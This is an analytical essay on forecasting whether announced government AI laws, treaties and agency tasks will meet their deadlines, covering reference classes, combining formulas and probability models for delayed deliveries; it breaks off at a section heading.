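Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the deepfake ban a year later as part of a data bill that was already under way. The rules for AI companies needed a bill of their own. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned the rules in July 2024 but listed no bill for them. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the legislation would come within the next year. By June 2025 ministers had delayed it until the next session of parliament at the earliest.

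Labour had a large enough majority to pass a law, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. By December it had decided to seek an international agreement first, using its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to consider a dedicated law afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

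Strictly speaking, the law is late, because nobody has formally withdrawn the promise. But a law that waits for an international agreement will not arrive before the agreement does, and a forecaster could reasonably treat this one as dropped until a minister names a new date.

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27, that also rewrote privacy law. In March 2023 the government said the AI rules would take effect no sooner than 2025. The House of Commons committee spent much of 2024 on the privacy clauses, which came first. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended parliament, so C-27 lapsed along with every other unfinished government bill. An earlier attempt at the privacy reform had lapsed in 2021, when Trudeau called an election. Evan Solomon, who became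 Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, soon said that the old bill would not return wholesale.

Counting how many bills are signed on time can hide the failure of a promised AI provision. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision, and Trump signed the rest on 4 July.

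Supporters then failed to attach the idea to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 the president ordered advisers to recommend a law, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat released a draft that would override state laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). McDaniel found that Congress was more willing to regulate AI but showed no sign of doing so quickly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

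Any bill still unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must start again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' midterm gains could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Such a law would differ from the one promised in 2025, which aimed to remove state rules without replacing them with a federal standard.

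### The two that did

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state AI law in the United States in May 2024, while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime". The law was to require developers and users of high-risk systems to manage the risk of discrimination from February 2026. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with one that starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

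The 2024 law was due to take effect 625 days after it was signed. If the new date holds, the wait will have been 959 days, about 11 months longer than planned and an overrun ratio of 1.5. That ratio understates the slippage, because the 2024 duties will never take effect. The new law drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences a decision about, for example, a job or a loan. After an unfavourable decision they must explain the software's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The privacy group EPIC objects that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt.

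Even the new date is not quite firm. Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it, or any replacement, until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires the attorney general to write rules on the content of the notices and on human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. If the rules are late, companies will be in the same position as European companies were before the AI Act's high-risk dates moved.

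South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, with a start date of 22 January 2026. The act and the decree that fills in its details took effect that day, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. An earlier version cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the legislature's term ended in May 2024, so the law was on time only by the date set in the version that passed.

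Preparations for South Korea's AI Basic Act ran late. The science ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published it on 8 September, 70 days late (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). A policy centre that the act provides for still did not exist in July 2026. The definition of "high-impact" AI, on which many of the duties depend, remained unclear. Of 101 Korean AI startups surveyed in December 2025, 98% said they were not ready. At least one lawmaker proposed postponing the act until January 2029.

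South Korea kept the start date for its AI law but suspended the penalties. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported the day before the law took effect that investigations and fines would not begin for at least a year. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, so Lee's description of the suspension as voiding the consequences of breaking the law is a little too strong. The fines were small anyway, at most 30 million won, or about $20,000.

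The EU faced similar problems and had to change its law, while the Korean ministry deferred enforcement on its own authority. A law can therefore start to apply on schedule while its enforcement is delayed, so forecasters need separate questions for the two.

### Treaties with target dates

International negotiators usually work to a date that governments set when they launch the talks. Three recent UN negotiations all overran their own timetables.

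The World Health Organization's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and to finish by their annual assembly in May 2024. They missed that date. They adopted a text in May 2025 by leaving out the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Negotiators had until May 2026 to finish the annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement without it.

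In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly launched talks on a treaty against plastic pollution, aiming to finish by the end of 2024. Talks in South Korea that December and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a text, largely because oil-producing countries would not accept limits on plastic production. In February 2026 delegates met for a day to elect a new chair.

The UN cybercrime convention is harder to score because it had two deadlines. The General Assembly wanted a draft during its 2023–24 session, and the negotiators planned to finish in February 2024. They agreed the text at an extra meeting that August, six months later than they had planned but about a month before the session closed. The assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, but it takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it.

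The table extends the comparison to older negotiations and one regional AI treaty. It counts calendar months from the decision or invitation that launched each negotiation to an agreed text.

| Text | Launched | Target | Text agreed | Months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | December 1997 | September 1997 | 11 | None |
| Cluster munitions ban | February 2007 | End of 2008 | May 2008 | 15 | None |
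| Mercury convention | February 2009 | February 2013 | January 2013 | 47 | None |
| Paris climate agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | December 2015 | 48 | None |
| UN cybercrime convention | May 2021 | February 2024 | August 2024 | 39 | 6 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 25 | 6 months |
| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | May 2024 | May 2025, without the annex | 41 | 12 months |
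| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | End of 2024 | None by February 2026 | 47 so far | At least 13 months |

Four of the eight texts were on time, or five if the cybercrime convention counts as on time, and governments eventually agreed on seven. The true on-time rate is probably below 50%, because people are more likely to remember famous successes. The durations are more useful than the on-time rate. The seven finished texts took a median of 39 months, and only one took less than a year.

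The two weapons bans were by far the fastest. Canada and Norway launched them outside the usual UN forums, invited countries that wanted a ban, and went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. This made agreement quick, but it left out the countries with the largest stockpiles, which limits the bans' value as precedents.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only AI treaty in the table. The organisation has 46 members, and the United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the talks. To reach agreement, the negotiators exempted national security and let each country decide how to apply the convention to private companies. The convention was six months late and weaker than its early drafts.

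### The global framework

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports.

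Every text in the table began with governments that had committed to negotiate. Guterres can only ask for an agreement, and no group of states had adopted his date. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes that he has become more vocal about AI as that time approaches. His successor will have to decide whether to take up his date for an agreement.

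Guterres had set a similar deadline in October 2023, when he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 24 November 2026, he told the Security Council that states should urgently launch the negotiations, which had still not begun, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

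The UN has moved faster on AI when it has asked less of governments and companies. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly settled the terms of both 11 months later and appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Neither body can oblige a government or a company to do anything. A declaration of principles by November 2027 therefore seems quite possible, especially with Britain, which wants one, presiding over a G20 summit. Independent oversight that covers American and Chinese developers is a different outcome, so anyone writing a forecasting question about "a framework" has to specify which of the two counts.

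### The rules on autonomous weapons

The two-year target for autonomous weapons has a firmer basis because governments set it themselves. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, pledged at the end of a Geneva conference to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that Russia's opposition weakened the result.

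News agencies described the same text differently. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasized a route to an agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed the lack of a firm commitment. Both descriptions are defensible because the pledge does not settle whether the rules will bind anyone. By late 2028, a finished expert report, a political declaration or a new protocol could each be presented as keeping the pledge.

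The convention's history is the closest reference class, and it is mixed. Its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2023 they told an expert group to formulate the elements of an instrument, preferably by the end of 2025, and the 2026 conference in effect gave the group another two years. Members have succeeded on a similar timetable once, with unexploded munitions. An expert group started work at the end of 2001, and members adopted a binding protocol in November 2003. They also negotiated on cluster munitions for four years but gave up in 2011, when a treaty agreed outside the convention was already in force. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

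### Will alarm speed things up?

The best argument that both UN processes will move faster than past negotiations did is that governments sometimes act very fast when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, they negotiated two conventions, on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and on helping after one, and adopted both on 26 September, five months later. Fear of AI is rising in a comparable way. Constantin places Reynolds's remarks at the end of a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Guterres put the subject before the Security Council. A serious AI accident could speed up these talks as Chernobyl sped up the nuclear ones, and the timing of such an accident can't be predicted from past negotiations.

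But alarmed governments still have to agree on who pays and who gives up an advantage. Negotiations on the pandemic agreement began while a pandemic was killing thousands of people a day, yet they ran a year late because richer and poorer countries disagreed about samples and vaccines. The United States left the talks in January 2025. A similar bargain is already forming over AI. According to Xinhua, participants in the Barbados summit wanted both human control of frontier AI and shared regional pools of computing power for poorer countries. The countries with the most advanced weapons and models have the most to lose from binding rules, and two of them were among the opponents in Geneva.

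British policy suggests that alarm about AI can even delay a law. The warnings of late 2026 brought the promised bill no closer, and ministers responded that the problem was international. Ministers control Parliament, but this response made their promise depend on international negotiations, which they do not control.

The objection seems stronger than the argument for speed, at least for rules with any force. Even after Chernobyl, the conventions that governments adopted quickly covered only warnings and assistance. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until June 1994, eight years after the accident. Guterres also asked for openness about serious AI incidents and near misses, and that part of his proposal has the best chance of being ready within a year.

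## Choosing the reference class when cases differ

Guterres's proposed AI framework resembles both the treaty talks that ran late and the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members were in place 17 months after governments agreed to create it. A forecaster who compares the framework with the treaties will give it much worse odds of meeting the November 2027 deadline than one who compares it with the panel. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such comparisons the reference class problem.

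In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek describes how an event can be classified in several ways and its probability can change with the classification. If a task belongs to two classes with different past on-time rates, we cannot tell from the records alone which rate applies. Narrowing the class does not solve the problem, because a class narrowed far enough contains only the task itself, which has no record.

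Philosophers usually treat the problem of choosing a reference class as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency among similar cases. Hájek argues that most rival theories face versions of it too. He answers that probability is always conditional, so "30%" is incomplete without a condition, as in "30% for a dated task in an AI order." He concedes that this does not tell anyone which condition to act on, but naming the class with every number is still a good habit for forecasters.

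Statistical methods can partly help with choosing a reference class. According to a University of Kent blog post, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose between classes with Akaike's information criterion, a formula that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for extra detail. This gives every user the same procedure, but it needs far more data than the few cases available for most government deadlines. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. Someone who forecasts a hundred deadlines can check, within each class, whether about 30% of the tasks given a 30% chance of being on time were on time.

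### Reference class tennis

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side names a class that supports its own conclusion. In his example, people argue about whether AI that improves itself would cause an abrupt change. The economist Robin Hanson compared the change with four past accelerations in growth, from the first animal brains to industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Another participant compared it with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky could have compared it with the origin of life. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that the right class had been obvious.

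Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework. If a student planned to finish three assignments nine or ten days early but finished each a day or two before the deadline, the next one will probably also be finished just before its deadline. In this example, the old cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument with his projection. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, on which the main issue is how well grounded the categories are. His point is fair, but Yudkowsky's comparison is easier to use as a test for government deadlines. By that test, a reference class is doubtful if the new task differs from its members more than they differ from one another.

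Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) and recommended dropping the phrase. People were using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people would trust these other methods because reference classes had done well in experiments. A later reviewer replied that the term marks a useful distinction and that the “taboo” slogan had made conversations worse. Another reader kept using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice sensible but stood by the original. Deadline forecasters can easily avoid the dispute, because a reference class consists of a list of cases and a count of outcomes, and a comparison that lacks either is an analogy.

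The best evidence for using reference classes on political questions comes from Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Trained volunteers tagged each forecast with the techniques they had used. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best tag. Volunteers chose their own tags, so they may have used comparison classes mostly on questions with obvious precedents, which are easier.

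Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting cautiously for the details of the case. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* recommends looking for comparisons even when an event seems unique, such as the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony. A forecaster must still choose which reference class to start from. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by one of the project's top forecasters, considers how long Kim Jong Un will live. The possible classes include North Korean men, his own relatives, dictators of small countries, and dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme, a class that contains only Kim. The essay recommends consulting several classes instead of searching for the correct one.

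A simple boundary for the reference class also helps, because it is harder to adjust to fit a preferred conclusion. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Meta question here* gives the example of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Its prospects look hopeless if the reference class is actions that people believed would give them an extremely long life. They look much better if the class is medical interventions with an accepted scientific theory behind them, but someone had to draw that boundary with cryonics in mind.

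### The Commerce Department's review of state AI laws

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a review of "onerous" state AI laws. According to Baker Botts, the review was to focus on laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. Naming a law would therefore make a legal claim that a state could dispute. On the day Trump signed, a forecaster estimating the chance of publication by 11 March 2026 could have drawn at least four answers from the records of the American tasks.

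| Reference class | Cases | Confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tasks checked since 2019, with or without a date, finished at all | 118 | 65 | 55% |
| Tasks with dates, finished on time | 99 | 54 | 55% |
| Tasks with dates in measures Trump signed, finished on time | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Documents that set rules for others, in measures Trump signed, finished on time | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The second row counts all 49 tasks in Biden's order that Stanford's researchers confirmed as on time, which is a little generous. Requiring a date does not change the rate, but leaving out Biden's order lowers it by 38 points, so the choice of president matters far more than whether a task has a date. The rate in the third row is a lower bound because it counts 12 tasks of unknown status as missed. If all 12 were on time, the rate would be 57%.

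The four documents in the last row are the nearest precedents with known outcomes. All are memos from the White House budget office (OMB), and none involved telling a state that its law conflicted with federal policy, so they are not contested in the same way as the review. Two tasks in the order, the Federal Trade Commission's statement and the conditions on broadband money, are closer matches. They were due on the same day as the review, so they had no outcomes yet, though both later ran late.

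Even the zero in the last row is open to dispute. OMB's memo on using AI was due in September 2021 under the AI in Government Act. Biden's order later asked for the same kind of memo within 150 days, and OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. The memo was therefore 30 months late under the Act but on time under the order. Counting it as on time changes the last row to 1 of 4, or 25%.

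The Commerce Department missed its deadline, and the review was still unpublished on 22 June, 103 days late, according to the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026). The miss does not prove that the narrow classes were right. It favours an on-time rate of 17% over one of 55% only mildly, because the chance of a miss is 83% at the first rate and 45% at the second. The category of contested legal documents should also be treated with some suspicion, because the pattern became clear only after agencies had missed the March deadlines.

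### Combining a narrow class with a broad one

A forecaster does not have to pick one row. Suppose *k* of the *n* cases in a narrow class were on time, and the on-time rate in a broader class is *m*. A combined estimate is

(*k* + *w* × *m*) / (*n* + *w*)

where *w* is the number of cases the broad rate is worth. The formula adds *w* imaginary cases to the narrow class, of which a share *m* were on time. When *w* equals *n*, the two rates count equally. In Bayesian terms, the broad rate is the starting belief and the narrow cases update it.

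For the Commerce review, the broad class could be the 30 dated tasks in measures Trump signed. If a third of the 12 tasks with unknown outcomes were on time, 9 of the 30 were, or 30%. With *w* set at 10, a narrow record of 1 in 4 gives (1 + 3) / (4 + 10), or 29%, and a record of 0 in 4 gives 21%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *w* and adds a narrow class with a perfect record.

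| *w* | Typical gap between narrow rates and 30% | 0 of 4 on time | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not defined | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 26 points | 10% | 27% | 77% |
| 4 | 20 points | 15% | 28% | 65% |
| 10 | 14 points | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| 20 | 10 points | 25% | 29% | 42% |
| 100 | 5 points | 29% | 30% | 33% |

The second column can help in choosing *w*. If on-time rates vary between narrow classes with a standard deviation of *s*, then *w* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1. When narrow classes differ greatly, the broad rate is a poor guide to any of them and *w* should be small. Nobody has measured *s* for government AI tasks, so a value of *w* such as 10 is a judgement, and it is worth trying several. The choice has little effect when the narrow and broad rates are close, but a large effect when, for example, the narrow class has four successes out of four and the broad rate is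 30%.

The formula assumes the two records are separate, but the four OMB documents are also among the 30 tasks. Removing them leaves 9 of 26, or 35%, and raises the estimate for 0 of 4 from 21% to 25%. The correction is small here, but it would be larger if the narrow class made up half of the broad one.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe a method by Bordley that starts from a reference class and updates it with a model of the project at hand. The combined forecast had a lower error than either part alone, but Bordley tested it on simulated decisions. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer instead gave more weight to the past cases most similar to the new one, and in their experiments this beat regression models. Others use a statistical measure of similarity to choose the cases, which leaves less room to pick convenient ones.

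The essay on multiple outside views contains an objection to all such weighting. Replying to a reader who wanted a rule for weights, its author wrote that they are better than nothing, but that a forecaster does better with a causal model of the subject, after which the choice of class matters less. To forecast Tesla's share price, the author would use option prices and ignore lists of similar companies. Government deadlines have no options market, and the nearest equivalent is a list of the steps a task requires and who controls each one. On the day Trump signed, such a list would have shown that Commerce had 90 days to write something that any state it named could challenge in court. That is a good reason to lean towards the narrow class, but the formula limits how far four cases should move the estimate.

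### Famous failures and changes of government

A reference class drawn from news reports will usually have a lower on-time rate than the true one. In April 2026 Axios listed the overdue tasks in Trump's order on state laws, and a forecaster who took the cases from that article would find none of three on time. WLF also included the Justice Department's task force, which met its deadline, so the count becomes one of four. Axios was reporting on missed deadlines, and a collection of such articles isn't a representative sample.

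The distortion can be large. If a share *p* of tasks are on time, and journalists report late tasks *r* times as often as punctual ones, the on-time rate among reported tasks is

*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))

If half of all tasks are on time and late ones are five times as likely to make the news, 17% of the tasks in the news will be on time. Lists of celebrated treaties have the opposite bias, because they favor successes. A forecaster can avoid this selection bias by listing every task on the day an order is signed, before anyone knows which will be late, and following all of them. For older records, the forecaster can start from a complete official list and apply a written rule for which cases count.

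After a change of government, the old record may describe people who have left. Dropping it wastes data, but counting it in full assumes that nothing changed. A compromise is to count each old case as a fraction of a case. If the 69 tasks from Biden's order count in full beside the 30 from Trump's measures, the broad rate rises from 30% to 59%. If each Biden task counts as a tenth of a case, the rate is 38%. The fraction is another judgement, but stating it lets other people challenge it.

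Elections can also change conditions for officials who stay. In the midterms of November 2026, Democrats won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale. Trump, who issued the orders that set the current tasks, is still president. From January, though, WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas, including questions to the Commerce Department about chip exports and the former US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Close scrutiny may have helped agencies meet the dates in Biden's order, but it could also take up the time of the lawyers who write the overdue documents. Since the direction of the effect is unclear, the election is a reason to lower *w*, which makes the old record worth fewer cases, but not to change *m*.

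For a task due after a change of president, the best precedents are tasks that also carried over from one administration to the next. In December 2020, Trump and Congress set 15 such tasks with deadlines, and agencies had verifiably finished two of them (13%) by November 2022.

### Whether AI tools have made the old record obsolete

Most of the projects and tasks in these records predate capable AI tools. If officials can now write software and documents much faster, future delays might be shorter than past ones.

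The evidence from governments is mostly self-reported by staff. In a British trial between November 2024 and February 2025, more than 1,000 technical staff reported that AI coding assistants saved them an average of 56 minutes a day. In another, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot for documents and email reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The UK's business department also evaluated Copilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity.

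People can badly misjudge how much time AI tools save them. In a 2025 randomised experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including those from the British trials.

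Governments are also using AI to read and write policy documents. In May 2025 the British government announced that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results close to those of officials. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The 30 days is an announced target with no track record.

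How much these tools shorten a schedule depends on which steps it contains.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What it cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing and testing code, moving old data | Agreement on what the system should do |
| Drafting | First drafts, legal research, checking | Approval by officials who answer for the text |
| Consultation | Sorting and summarising responses | The weeks people have to respond, and meetings |
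| Procurement | Writing tenders, comparing bids | Legal minimum periods and challenges by losing bidders |
| Litigation | Research and filings | The court's calendar and the other side's choices |
| Politics | Briefings and draft amendments | Votes and bargaining |

The law sets some of the limits. EU rules, for example, normally require buyers in an open competition to give companies at least 30 days to submit electronic bids, and then to wait at least ten days before signing the contract.

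AI could have helped with only some of the delays around the March 2026 deadlines. It could have helped the agency in charge of the broadband money read the comments that held up its guidance, but it could not have brought forward the gathering of state officials in Washington that, according to Broadband Breakfast, the agency was also waiting for. The Federal Trade Commission took 202 days to publish a proposal, before public comment had even begun. Either its staff made little use of drafting tools or drafting was not what held them up.

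Litigation can go quickly when the other side gives way. xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026. According to WLF, the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. But WLF expects most such cases to be long and complex. How long a case takes depends mainly on the opponent, who can use AI too.

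If AI makes a share *s* of a project's schedule *f* times faster, the new duration is 1 − *s* + *s*/*f* of the old one. Danish ministries' IT projects took an average of 17 months to reach the start of development. If development then took 18 months and AI made all of it twice as fast, the total would fall by about a quarter, from 35 months to 26, and even with instant development it would still be 17 months.

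Projects can still finish late when AI speeds up the work, because planners who expect it to save time will promise earlier dates. If a project that used to take 24 months against a plan of 18 now takes 16 against a plan of 12, the overrun ratio is still 1.33. The ratio would rise if ministers cut the planned time by a larger proportion than the tools cut the actual time. Past durations are therefore likely to go out of date sooner than past overrun ratios, especially for projects that are mostly coding.

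The combining formula can incorporate new evidence as it arrives. About 20% of public-sector IT projects finished on time in McKinsey's data. Suppose three of the first four comparable projects built with AI agents also finish on time. For a project that is mostly code, where the old record may have lost much of its value, a *w* of 4 gives the next project a 48% chance of finishing on time. For a project that depends on procurement and several agencies, a *w* of 20 is more suitable and gives 29%.

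## Turning an announced date into a probability

A combined on-time rate gives only the chance that something arrives by its first announced date. People waiting for a report or a new system also want to know how likely it is to arrive six months late or not at all. To estimate that, a forecaster needs the reference class's eventual delivery rate and the spread of overrun ratios among the items that arrived.

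### The model

Let *p* be the eventual delivery rate and *F*(*r*) the share of delivered items whose overrun ratio was at most *r*. The chance of delivery by *r* times the planned duration is

*p* × *F*(*r*)

Suppose governments eventually deliver 90% of the items in some class. Of the delivered items, 30% arrive on time and 60% arrive within 1.5 times the planned duration. Then *p* is 0.9, *F*(1) is 0.3 and *F*(1.5) is 0.6, so a new item has a 27% chance of arriving on time and a 54% chance of arriving within 1.5 times the planned duration. These values are illustrative.

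If nothing has appeared by ratio *s*, the chance of delivery by the later ratio *r* becomes

*p*(*F*(*r*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *p* × *F*(*s*))

The numerator is the original chance of delivery between *s* and *r*. The denominator is the original chance of no delivery by *s*, whether the item is late or will never arrive. In the example, if the announced date has passed without delivery, the chance of delivery by 1.5 times the planned duration is 0.27 / 0.73, or 37%.

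The next table applies this to a 12-month plan. It adds two more illustrative values, *F*(2) = 0.75 and *F*(3) = 0.9.

| Nothing delivered by | By month 12 | By month 18 | By month 24 | By month 36 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the plan | 27% | 54% | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| Month 12 | | 37% | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Month 18 | | | 29% | 59% | 78% |
| Month 24 | | | | 42% | 69% |
| Month 36 | | | | | 47% |

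The values in the last column fall because silence suggests that the item may have been cancelled, not just delayed. After three years, the chance that it will ever arrive is about 50%.

Fox's recollection of other curriculum teams had the same two parts. About 60% finished, and those that did took seven to ten years. The group's own estimates, which Flyvbjerg gives as 18 to 30 months, centred on two years, so *F* was zero up to a ratio of 3.5 and reached 1 at a ratio of 5. If the finishing times were spread evenly, a team that had not finished after eight years had a 50% chance of ever finishing.

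The formula assumes that governments drop projects without announcing it. If officials would have announced a share *c* of cancellations by now, and have not announced one for this project, the denominator becomes 1 − *p* × *F*(*s*) − *c*(1 − *p*). With *c* at one half, the probability rises from 37% to 40%.

An office that misses a date usually announces another. The forecaster can divide the time from the original start to the new date by the originally planned duration, then look up the probability for that ratio in the reference class. In the example, a replacement date of month 18 gets a probability of 37%. The office may know more by then, which would justify a higher figure, but the broadband agency announced several new dates for its guidance, and states were still waiting for most of it months later.

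The model does not suit dates of application, because nobody has to deliver anything for a law's duties to begin. The forecaster should estimate the chance that the legislature amends the law first, and subtract it from 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of language models trained to forecast events, includes a simple formula for this. If an event happened *k* times in *n* years, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is

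1 − exp(−*k* × *t* / *n*)

This treats the event as equally likely at any moment. It gives a probability of zero when *k* is zero, so if the law has never been amended, the forecaster needs a broader reference class with at least one amendment.

### Signals that justify an adjustment

The evidence is strongest for dependence on others. The EU's Entry/Exit System slipped while every country had to start on the same day, and the three American documents of March 2026 that affected states' legal or financial position were all very late. Australia's planned AI regulator also depends on others, because the chance that it ever opens cannot be higher than the chance that parliament passes its law. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), that law will also require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly.

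A deadline can also slip when several parties must meet it, even if no law is involved. On 3 December 2026 the chairs of the White House's AI task force and leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Six companies have signed the accord. If each had an independent 90% chance of hiring in time, the chance that all six would do so is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%. The companies watch one another, so their results are probably correlated, which would make the chance that all six hire in time higher than these figures.

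The accord also has no formal penalty. Penalties seem to help when they are quick and likely, since the Waterloo students met most of the deadlines other people set but missed most of their own. Distant penalties help much less. EU countries usually transpose directives late even though they risk fines for it.

A published draft is a reason to raise *p* because it shows that the work exists, but it is weak evidence of when the final text will come. The White House budget office finished its memo on government AI use almost five months after the draft, while the European Commission's guidance on serious incidents had no final text ten months after its draft. If nobody has taken the first step, that is a reason to lower *p*. The European Parliament briefing notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models. The first high-risk standard needed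 about 41 months from request to legal effect, so a general-purpose standard has almost no chance of reaching that point before 2028.

Money is a weaker signal than it looks. Canada's institute was well funded but slow, and Germany's opened without a settled long-term budget. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments, according to Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). That backing is a good reason to expect the lab to exist in some form, but "up to" leaves room for much less, and the sum doesn't indicate how soon anyone will start work.

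The evidence that naming a responsible official helps meet deadlines is also thin. Biden's order named officials and did well, but it differed from earlier measures in other ways too, so nobody can tell how much naming them helped.

A forecaster can limit these adjustments by working in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds turns 27% into 43%, and halving them turns it into 16%. None of the records is large enough to measure the effect of a single signal, so a factor of two seems a sensible limit for each signal. The forecaster should also skip any signal that every case in the class shares. For example, the rate for a class of legally contested documents already reflects delays caused by lawyers.

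### A report due 90 days after an executive order

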